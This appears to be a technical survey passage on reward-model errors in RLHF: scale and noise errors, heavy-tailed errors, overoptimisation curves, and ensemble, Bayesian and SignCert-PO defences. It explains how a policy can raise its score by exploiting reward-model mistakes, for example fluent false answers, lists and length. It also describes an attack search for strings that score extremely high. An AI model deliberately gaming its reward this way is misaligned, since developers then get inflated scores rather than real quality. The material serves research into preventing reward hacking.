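The target distribution multiplies each response's probability under π0 by exp(r/β), so the effect of a reward error depends on how the error varies across the responses to a prompt. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the target, as long as training uses the raw reward rather than a transform such as the log-sigmoid.

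### Scale errors

A scale error in the reward has the same effect as changing β. The annotators' noise scale τ produces this error because comparisons determine only the reward divided by τ. The table uses β = 1 and true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in every row.

| Annotators' τ | Fitted rewards | Target for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |
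| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 |

Each reward model predicts its own annotators' choices perfectly, so a calibration test would find nothing wrong. Yet the trained model would evade the question 4% of the time if one group of annotators supplied the preferences and 33% of the time if another group did.

If τ is the same for every prompt, retuning β repairs the error completely. With τ = 2, setting β to 0.5 restores the middle row. Developers who choose β by judging the trained model's responses make this correction without knowing τ. Reusing a β from another project causes problems. For example, a team that replaces human annotators with a more consistent language model but keeps its old β will push its model harder toward high-reward responses than before. That helps if the reward is right, but it magnifies any flaws in the reward.

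### Noise that varies between prompts

If τ varies from prompt to prompt, the fitted reward is r/τ(x) and the target is proportional to π0 × exp(r / (β × τ(x))). Each prompt therefore has its own effective β, and no single β gives the intended target on prompts with different τ. Suppose annotators have τ = 0.5 on formatting questions and τ = 2 on medical questions, and the three responses to each question have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Setting β = 2 gives the intended target on the formatting question but (0.27, 0.32, 0.41) on the medical one. Lowering β to 0.5 corrects the medical target but changes the formatting target to (0.97, 0.03, 0.00).

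Training is weaker on prompts where people judge inconsistently, regardless of how much evidence there is, so the weakness is not sensible caution. With a million labels on the medical question, a developer would know for certain that A is best, and the target would still be almost flat. A separate β for each prompt would fix this, but the developer would need to know τ(x), which requires information beyond people's choices, such as graded preferences.

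Retuning β also fails when an error changes the ratios between reward gaps on one prompt. In an earlier example, unmodelled random answers turned true rewards of 4, 1 and 0 into 2.65, 0.89 and 0. Lowering β from 1 to 0.66 restores the intended 55-fold boost for the first response relative to the third, but it boosts the second relative to the third by a factor of 3.8 instead of the intended 2.7.

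### How far a bounded error can move the target

Suppose the fitted reward r̂ is never more than ε away from the true reward r on some prompt. Each response's weight then changes by a factor between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β). The normalising constant is the sum of the weights, so it changes by a factor in the same range. Writing Z for the true constant and Ẑ for the fitted one,

π̂(y) / π*(y) = exp((r̂(y) − r(y)) / β) × Z / Ẑ ≤ exp(2ε/β).

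The same argument gives a lower limit of exp(−2ε/β). With ε = 0.1, the largest possible factor is 1.2 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.1, and about 490 million at β = 0.01, which is within the range developers use.

A rare response's probability rises by a factor close to the bound when the reward model overrates that response by ε and underrates every other response by ε. The factor is smaller for a common response. In the toy example with β = 1, overrating C by 0.5 and underrating A and B by 0.5 raises C's probability from 0.18 to 0.37, a factor of 2.1, which is below the bound of 2.7.

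Nobody knows the largest error of a real reward model, because tests on held-out comparisons measure typical errors. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, define a measure that connects the two. They first convert rewards to percentiles under π0, so that scores run from 0 to 1. In the notation used here, their "tilted error" is

β × ln(average over π0 of exp((r − r̂)² / β)).

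The tilted error is close to the mean squared error when β is large, and approaches the square of the largest error as β approaches 0. Suppose a reward model is almost exactly right about 999 responses in 1,000 but ranks the worst response best. Its mean squared error is 0.001, while its tilted error is 0.002 at β = 1, 0.31 at β = 0.1 and 0.93 at β = 0.01. Training harder, with a smaller β, therefore makes the result depend more on mistakes that are too rare to show up in an accuracy test.

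### Independent errors

How much of a rise in the score is real depends on how the errors relate to quality. The simplest case makes them independent. Suppose that, among responses from π0, true quality v is normal with mean 0 and variance s², the error e is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², and the score is v + e. (σ is a standard deviation here, not the logistic function.) The target is then proportional to

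exp(−v²/(2s²) + v/β) × exp(−e²/(2σ²) + e/β).

Completing the square in the first factor gives

−v²/(2s²) + v/β = −(v − s²/β)²/(2s²) + a constant,

so under the target, quality is still normal with variance s², but its mean has moved from 0 to s²/β. The same step moves the mean error to σ²/β. The average score therefore rises by (s² + σ²)/β, and the real share of that gain is

s² / (s² + σ²).

If errors vary as much as quality does, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, at any β. With s = σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the score rises by 4 and quality by 2. The KL divergence from π0 is (s² + σ²)/(2β²), which is 4 here. A perfect reward would have raised quality by 2.8 for the same KL.

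*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same share for the average quality of responses with a given score. It notes that if all errors were of this kind, quality would always rise with the score. In the paper's experiments, quality eventually fell, so other kinds of error must have been present.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless because very large ones are rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

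Suppose the probability of a reward error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like π0, raises its average score by about 15 at a KL from π0 of only 0.15. If it instead gives responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it also gains about 15, at a KL of 0.0003. In both cases, at least 99% of the model's responses are as good as before. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, gaining 15 from error alone would require a KL of more than 110.

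Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if scores under π0 are heavy-tailed, some model achieves any given average score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, that model's average quality is essentially no better than π0's, so the KL penalty gives no protection. When scores are heavy-tailed, the standard target also does not exist, because the average of exp(r/β) under π0 is infinite at every β.

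A language model has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but it still matters whether they behave that way over their actual range. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, but the evidence was ambiguous on random strings of tokens. They also used a method designed to find attacks on chatbots to search for strings with extreme scores. Giving the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

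The search found no sign of a heavy tail, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it does not rule one out. A developer can remove the risk by capping the reward. But when true value is heavy-tailed, a cap also removes real differences in value. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would get the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

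### Errors linked to quality

If the tails are light, independent errors cannot make quality fall as β decreases. Differentiating the target's average true reward with respect to 1/β gives

rate of change = covariance of r and r̂ under the current target.

When errors are independent of quality, this covariance equals the variance of the true reward, which is never negative. Quality falls only when, among the responses the model now favours, those with higher scores tend to be worse, and this can happen only if the errors depend on quality.

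One badly overrated response is enough to change the target. We can add a fluent but completely false explanation to the toy example as response D. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it 4. π0 produces D with probability 0.001, and we reduce C's probability to 0.499 to compensate.

| β | Probability of D | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
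| 1 | 2% | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 1.70 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 2.17 | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 3.87 | −0.81 |

The score rises throughout the table, but true reward peaks near β = 0.7 and then collapses, which is overoptimisation. Only 0.2% of random pairs from π0 would include D, so a reward model could rank 99.8% of pairs correctly and still produce these results.

Errors that average zero at every level of quality can also stop quality from improving as scores rise. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with spread 1. Ordinary responses, with quality between −1 and 1, have normal errors with spread 2, and the rest have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large positive errors, because responses good enough to score that high without error are even rarer. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of responses above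 it approaches 1, rather than returning to 0 as the paper says. This is because responses near the top of the ordinary range need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold. With either limit, average quality levels off, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it could keep rising.

### Best-of-n and the size of errors

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so shifts, scale errors and noise that varies only between prompts leave its choices unchanged. It also limits the damage from an overrated response, because it can return a response only if it appears among the n draws. No response therefore becomes more than n times as likely as under π0, however high its score.

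In the example with D, best-of-16 picks D 1.6% of the time and A 96% of the time. The average true reward of its picks is 1.92, higher than the exponential target achieves at any β. The target does worse because it weights D by its inflated score of 4. But best-of-n also overoptimises if n is large enough. Best-of-1,000 picks D 63% of the time, and the average true reward falls to 0.10.

Soft best-of-n connects the two methods. It draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Aminian and colleagues explain that it becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches 0 and approaches the exponential target as n grows. The size of the rewards matters again at any β above 0.

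Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study this procedure in a regression problem simple enough to solve mathematically. If the judge's reward is close to the truth, drawing more samples always helps. If it is badly wrong, drawing more than an optimal number of samples increases the error. For a fixed number of samples, there is also an optimal β, which is lower for better judges. They found the same kinds of optima when small language models answered school mathematics questions and another model scored the answers.

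### How quality falls during optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation systematically in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model's "gold" scores, always preferring the higher-scoring response. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

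With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but its β is not the KL coefficient.) The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at ln d = a/b − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

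Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The larger of two language models gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

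Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two. At equal reward-model scores, the two methods had much closer gold scores, and reinforcement learning eventually peaked higher.

The KL penalty made training settle earlier, as early stopping would, but did not improve the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they ran their other experiments without the penalty. A scale error in the reward has little effect in those experiments, because there is no β for it to distort and the optimiser adjusts for the size of the gradient.

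They attribute the steady loss in these curves mainly to independent noise, and the eventual decline to responses unlike those the reward model had seen. Kwa and colleagues similarly infer that errors depend on quality, because they found light tails in open reward models and light-tailed independent errors would not cause a decline. They add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

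### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how their curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their mathematical model gives each possible response an independent normal reward with spread s. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and may move at most a KL of K from the starting model. The average gain in true reward is then at most

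s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K matches the normal case above with a perfect reward. The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The best of N normal values is at most s√(2 ln N) above the average. As far as the developer can tell, responses that nobody compared are no better than average.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that achieves at least 1/√2 of this bound when K and the amount of data are large. The result holds for error-free labels and for Bradley-Terry labels with any fixed τ, though it may take more data to appear when labels are noisier. It suggests that K should grow with ln(pM), so raising the useful KL by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

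The theory leaves out most of what a reward model does. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas a real network learns features that carry over to new responses. The evidence for the rule therefore has to come from experiments.

In those, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 600 responses to each, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using more prompts to get more data. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using both best-of-n and reweighting the responses by exp(r/β), which approximates the target without training. For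 each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any n or β.

For the smallest reward model and best-of-n, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results rule out growth as fast as √M, but they do not distinguish √(ln M) from ln M for this model. For the two larger reward models, statistical tests on noise-free data favoured √(ln M).

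The researchers then drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model, which flipped 33.6% of them. That is the error rate annotators would have if every pair had a reward gap of 0.68 and τ were 1. The fits were only slightly worse. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model with best-of-n, √(ln M) explained 95.1% of the variation and ln M explained 95.4%. With reweighting, the figures were 94.7% and 94.9%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, √(ln M) still fit slightly better under both methods. The researchers did not run the 4-billion-parameter model on noisy labels.

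Even when a third of the labels are wrong, more data keeps helping at a similarly slow rate. This noise is favourable, though, because the labels followed the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward models assumed, and the flips fell mostly on close pairs. Choosing the best β afterwards also hides any overall scale error. A developer without gold scores would have to guess the best β.

### Choosing the weights with known answers

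If a developer does have some reliable answers, they can set the strength of the reward directly. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, sample from a "tempered and tilted" distribution,

π(y) ∝ π0(y)^α × exp(r(y)/β).

An α above 1 sharpens the reference model towards its most probable responses, and an α of 0 removes its influence. Slocum and colleagues used the same family of targets to preserve variety, whereas the aim here is to limit the damage from a bad reward. The method fits α and 1/β to maximise the average true reward on a small set of examples, and it allows negative values.

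One test used multiple-choice science questions, some with pictures. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model answered 63.4% correctly when sampling and 66.1% when always choosing its most probable answer. The researchers combined it with artificial rewards of varying accuracy and fitted the two weights, α and 1/β, on 200 questions. On the other 4,041, the combination was generally better than the model or the reward alone. When the reward was very accurate, the fitted α was near 0. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, the fitted 1/β became negative because the answer with the highest reward was less likely to be correct than a random choice.

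A second test combined four language models on school mathematics problems, using each model's average log-probability per token as a score. One model wrote up to 200 candidate solutions, and the test used 200 problems with known answers to set the weight of each score. Picking the candidate with the highest weighted score beat the best simple best-of-n method by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points when any of the three weaker models wrote the candidates. When the strongest model wrote them, weighted scoring made no real difference (84.3% against 84.5%).

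Fitting the weights this way corrects a reward with the wrong overall scale or even the wrong sign, but not noise that varies between prompts, because every prompt gets the same α and β. It also requires answers that someone can check, which are rare in open-ended conversation.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor guide for reinforcement learning. The reason lies in the gradient. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable log-weight, and the slope of the average reward with respect to that log-weight is

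π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

At the start of training in the toy example, the slopes are 0.26 for A, 0.09 for B and −0.35 for C. If the rewards were 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, the order would be the same, but every slope would be 100 times smaller.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to (reward variance)^(−1/3), where reward variance is the variance of the reward over responses from the current policy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. As a result, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train it fast if it gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. For best-of-n, by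 contrast, perfect accuracy is always optimal.

The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and used an existing reward model as the true reward. It also used six other reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, and the sixth was made by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards while keeping their order. With all rewards on a common scale, the sixth had a variance of 0.11 and perfect accuracy. The reward model trained only on the policy's own responses had a variance of 0.63 and ranked 66% of the policy's pairs correctly.

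Training on the squeezed reward improved true quality much more slowly than training on the less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), a learned reward improved true quality more than the true reward did (variance 0.26). With longer training, quality under the learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Across this handful of rewards, the correlation with improvement in true quality after one epoch was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.94 for a combination of the two.

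Inconsistent annotators can therefore both move the target closer to π0 and slow training towards it, because the fitted reward gaps are small on prompts where τ is high. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant may not help. Doubling them quadruples their variance, but training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled responses, so the noise in that estimate grows along with the signal. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, and the pattern did not change.

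## Adjusting the target for uncertainty about the reward

The target distribution, π0 × exp(r/β), needs one reward per response, but comparisons give only a posterior over rewards. So a developer has to reduce each response's range of plausible rewards to one number, its effective reward, before exponentiating.

In the toy example, suppose the developer is certain that A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, but is uncertain about C's, perhaps because annotators have seen few evasive answers. C's reward has a normal posterior with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, and β is 1.

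### Three effective rewards

One option is to pick the model with the highest expected objective. Expectations add, so for any model π

E[Σ π(y) r(y)] = Σ π(y) μ(y),

and the KL penalty does not depend on the reward. The best model is therefore the standard target with the posterior mean in place of the reward. σ drops out, and the target stays at (0.53, 0.29, 0.18).

The Bayesian reading of RLHF, in which exp(r/β) is the probability that a response is "optimal", gives a different answer. If r is uncertain, that probability is the average of exp(r/β) over the posterior. Hahami and colleagues convert that average back into an effective reward:

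r_opt = β ln E[exp(r/β)].

For a normal posterior this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so C's effective reward rises from 0 to 0.5. Uncertainty raises the effective reward because the exponential curves upwards. A reward far above C's mean raises the average of the exponential by more than an equally likely reward the same distance below the mean lowers it.

The third option is cautious. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces the posterior p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between them:

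r_rob = minimum over Q of {E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p)} = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)].

If the posterior is normal, the adversary does best by shifting the whole distribution down by some distance d, which adds a penalty of βd²/(2σ²). The shifted mean plus the penalty, μ − d + βd²/(2σ²), is smallest at d = σ²/β, where it equals μ − σ²/(2β). C's effective reward falls to −0.5.

| Rule | Effective reward of C | Target for A, B, C | Expected objective |
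|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 | 1.027 |
| Average of exp(r/β) | 0.5 | 0.47, 0.26, 0.26 | 1.005 |
| Worst case at price β | −0.5 | 0.57, 0.31, 0.12 | 1.013 |

If the adversary were limited to κ units of KL instead of being penalized for each unit, it could shift the curve by up to σ√(2κ). The uncertainty penalty would then grow with the standard deviation instead of the variance, and researchers have tried both forms.

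The choice matters more at low β. At β = 0.1, the optimistic rule gives C an effective reward of 5, compared with 2 for A. C therefore gets nearly all the probability, even though it has only a 2% chance of being better than A under the posterior.

### When each rule makes sense

Both the mean and the optimistic rule can be called Bayesian, but the mean averages the objective, while the optimistic rule conditions on an event that nobody observed. Suppose C's reward is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. At β = 1, conditioning on "optimal" raises the probability that the reward is 1 from 50% to 88%, without any new evidence about C. A developer who trains a model once and releases it has no reason to use the optimistic rule. Optimism is easier to defend while people are still labelling the model's responses, because new comparisons will expose an overrated response, but a response that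 the model never gives stays untested.

If the posterior is right and only the average reward matters, the mean is the best choice, and a cautious rule gives a slightly lower average reward, as the last column of the table shows. Caution may still be justified if bad answers do more harm than good answers do good, or if the posterior is wrong, particularly about the unusual, high-scoring responses that training favours. Hahami and colleagues propose the cautious rule for the second reason, as a defence against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model.

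### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Ensembles of reward models came before this theory. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of the cautious rule. If each member is an equally likely guess at the reward, r_rob approaches the mean as the adversary's penalty β grows and the minimum as β approaches 0. If the posterior is normal, r_rob exactly equals the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β).

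The scores from a real ensemble may not be normally distributed. For example, if eight of ten members score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2, the mean is 1.2, the variance is 2.56, and the minimum is −2.

| β | Exact cautious reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.60 |

At low β, the variance penalty pushes the reward far below the lowest score that any member gave, to a value that no weighting of the members can justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default, because small ensembles give little information about the finer shape of the posterior. Even the variance, when estimated from five members, has a typical error of about 71%.

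Using the mean assumes that uncertainty does not matter, and using the variance penalty assumes that the posterior is roughly normal. The minimum suits a developer who thinks the reward model could be wrong by almost any amount, but it ignores every score except the lowest. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity, which leaves one less setting to tune, but the derivation does not require this.

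### Whose reward is uncertain?

The toy example assumed that A's reward is certain and C's is not, but comparisons can show only that the gap between the two rewards is uncertain. Which response carries that uncertainty depends on where the developer sets the zero level.

Fixing C's reward at 0 moves the uncertainty to A and B, whose rewards now rise and fall together with a standard deviation of 1, so the cautious rule penalises them. A third convention sets the average reward under π0 to 0. Since π0 gives C half the probability, this splits the uncertainty equally, and all three responses get the same penalty.

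| Convention | Cautious target for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| A's reward fixed | 0.57, 0.31, 0.12 |
| C's reward fixed | 0.47, 0.26, 0.26 |
| Average under π0 fixed | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |

Every row uses the same evidence. With C fixed, the cautious rule gives the same target that the optimistic rule gave before, and with the average fixed, the cautious rule gives the target for the posterior mean. The posterior mean gives the same target under every convention.

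Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that the minimum and median of an ensemble are meaningless if each member has its own zero level for a prompt. Like *RewardUQ*, they add a penalty that pulls every member towards a common zero level. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres rewards on the distribution that produced the training responses before taking a minimum. Both steps make the members comparable, but the choice of centre still affects the result. It is best to use a meaningful baseline, such as the reference model's usual answer, so that the penalty for uncertainty reflects how unsure we are that a response improves on that answer.

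### Errors that the ensemble cannot see

An ensemble's disagreement measures only the errors that its members do not share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences. If J members have errors with variance s², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average score's error = s² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

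expected disagreement = s² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With five members and s = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 triples the error variance of the average, from 0.2 to 0.6, but halves the disagreement among members, from 0.8 to 0.4. The variance penalty therefore shrinks as the average becomes less reliable. Adding members barely helps, because at ρ = 0.5 the error variance never falls below 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the ensemble's scores alone. If every member overrates lists by 1, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really made responses better by 1. Detecting the error takes an outside measure of quality. One stronger judge is not enough, because random noise in the judge's scores looks exactly like an error that all the members share. They suggest using two measures with independent errors, such as an exact answer checker and a separate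 judge. Because the two measures' noise is independent, it does not contribute to the covariance between the ensemble's errors against one measure and its errors against the other.

A larger ensemble does not remove a bias that its members share. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), training on such an ensemble converges to the policy that suits the biased average reward.

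A wrong noise model is one source of shared error, because the members usually all assume the same noise model. In an earlier example, people answered at random 10% of the time, and a plain Bradley-Terry fit estimated a true gap of 4 as 2.65. After 10,000 comparisons of that pair, the posterior for the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. At β = 1, the cautious rule would adjust the reward by 0.0008, while the error is 1.35, and more data would shrink the adjustment without reducing the error.

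### Early experiments with ensembles and Laplace posteriors

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy. Their main ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random.

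For best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimisation, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, these last two rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

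The flipped labels did not follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the better response won 75% of the time regardless of the reward gap. Under that model, the labels for any one pair implied a gap of 1.1. Being conservative about uncertain rewards still helped, although best-of-n with a single reward model only requires ranking the responses correctly.

These results support caution in general more than they support the formula λ = 1/(2β). In one set of reinforcement learning runs, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1, including with β = 0.01, where the formula gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, suggest that a freely tuned λ may make up for poorly calibrated variances.

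Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each into five reward models. On summaries of Reddit posts and on helpfulness, the 25 reward models of each size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 responses was best.

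"Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking" compared ensembles of five reward models whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When 3-billion-parameter reward models were used for best-of-n selection on the Reddit summaries, a larger reward model rated the selected summary above the starting model's in 90% of cases for the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. The larger model had been trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separately prompted PaLM 2 model also favoured ensembles, but its judgments revealed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did.

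The method of combining the ensemble members' scores mattered less than how much the members differed. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum was generally worse. No method could correct mistakes that every member made. For example, when a policy was trained for helpfulness, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

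A Laplace posterior needs only one fitted reward model. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to the low-rank adapters of a 70-million-parameter reward model. They reduced each reward by a multiple of its standard deviation or variance. They used the same policy, gold model and maximum of 12,500 responses as Coste and colleagues.

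With the ordinary reward model, the gold score began to fall at large n. Both penalties reduced this overoptimisation, the variance penalty perhaps slightly more. An ensemble with a Laplace posterior for each member did better still. However, its formula for the combined variance treats the members' errors as independent. For five members with a variance of 1 each, the formula gives 0.2, but the combined variance would be 0.6 if the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

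### Distrusting individual updates

Some newer methods change how much each response affects training instead of lowering its reward. They build on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The difference is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

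One bad score can therefore distort training on a whole group of responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good, short answer scored 8, but a long one full of buzzwords scored 20 and raised the average to 9. Training would then make the good answer less likely because it scored below average. The paper's reward model predicts a range for each reward, and responses with wide ranges get less weight. The method sets the width of the ranges using held-out data from the reward model's training distribution. Its coverage guarantee assumes that new responses resemble those data, but the resemblance weakens as the policy changes.

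Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on whether an advantage has the right sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip it. The answer is

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group's average.

The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε = 0.2 and two responses lie at distance 2 from the average. An advantage of 1 has Δ = 0.5 and shrinks to 0.6. An advantage of 0.2 has Δ = 0.1 and becomes −0.2, so training pushes that response in the opposite direction. In each batch, the method sets ε so that the advantage changes sign for a chosen fraction of responses.

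This avoids the problem of the zero level, because a constant added to every reward cancels when the method subtracts the group's average. It also doesn't need an ensemble or the reward model's training data. But it treats every direction of change in the weights as equally plausible, whereas a Laplace posterior allows less change in directions that the comparisons covered well. If the reward model is firmly wrong about a response, Δ is large, so the method leaves the error almost unchanged.

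Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses that a gold model preferred to human-written reference responses. GPT-4.1 Nano was the gold model for the 3-billion- and 2.8-billion-parameter policies.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Variance-penalised ensemble | SignCert-PO |
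|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO beat ordinary training in five of the six settings, by a wide margin for the smallest policy. In the sixth, it was slightly behind ordinary training, and BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained, did best with 78.3%. The variance-penalised ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all four summary tests, although the early experiments would suggest otherwise. To keep the total size comparable, the ensemble had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model. Several results, including four of the ensemble's six, come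 from a single run.

SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. With the smallest policy, true quality collapsed under both SignCert-PO and ordinary training at β = 0.001. At β = 0.01, SignCert-PO won 60% of comparisons and ordinary training won 21%. SignCert-PO's advantage was largest when the reward model had been trained on the fewest comparisons.

### Changing the prior

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* tries to improve the posterior instead of subtracting a penalty for its spread. It models the reward as a sum of many factors, each with a strength that varies by response and a weight that all responses share. Strengths and weights cannot be negative, and the prior favours values near zero. The hope is that a few meaningful factors will explain people's choices, leaving little weight for superficial ones such as length.

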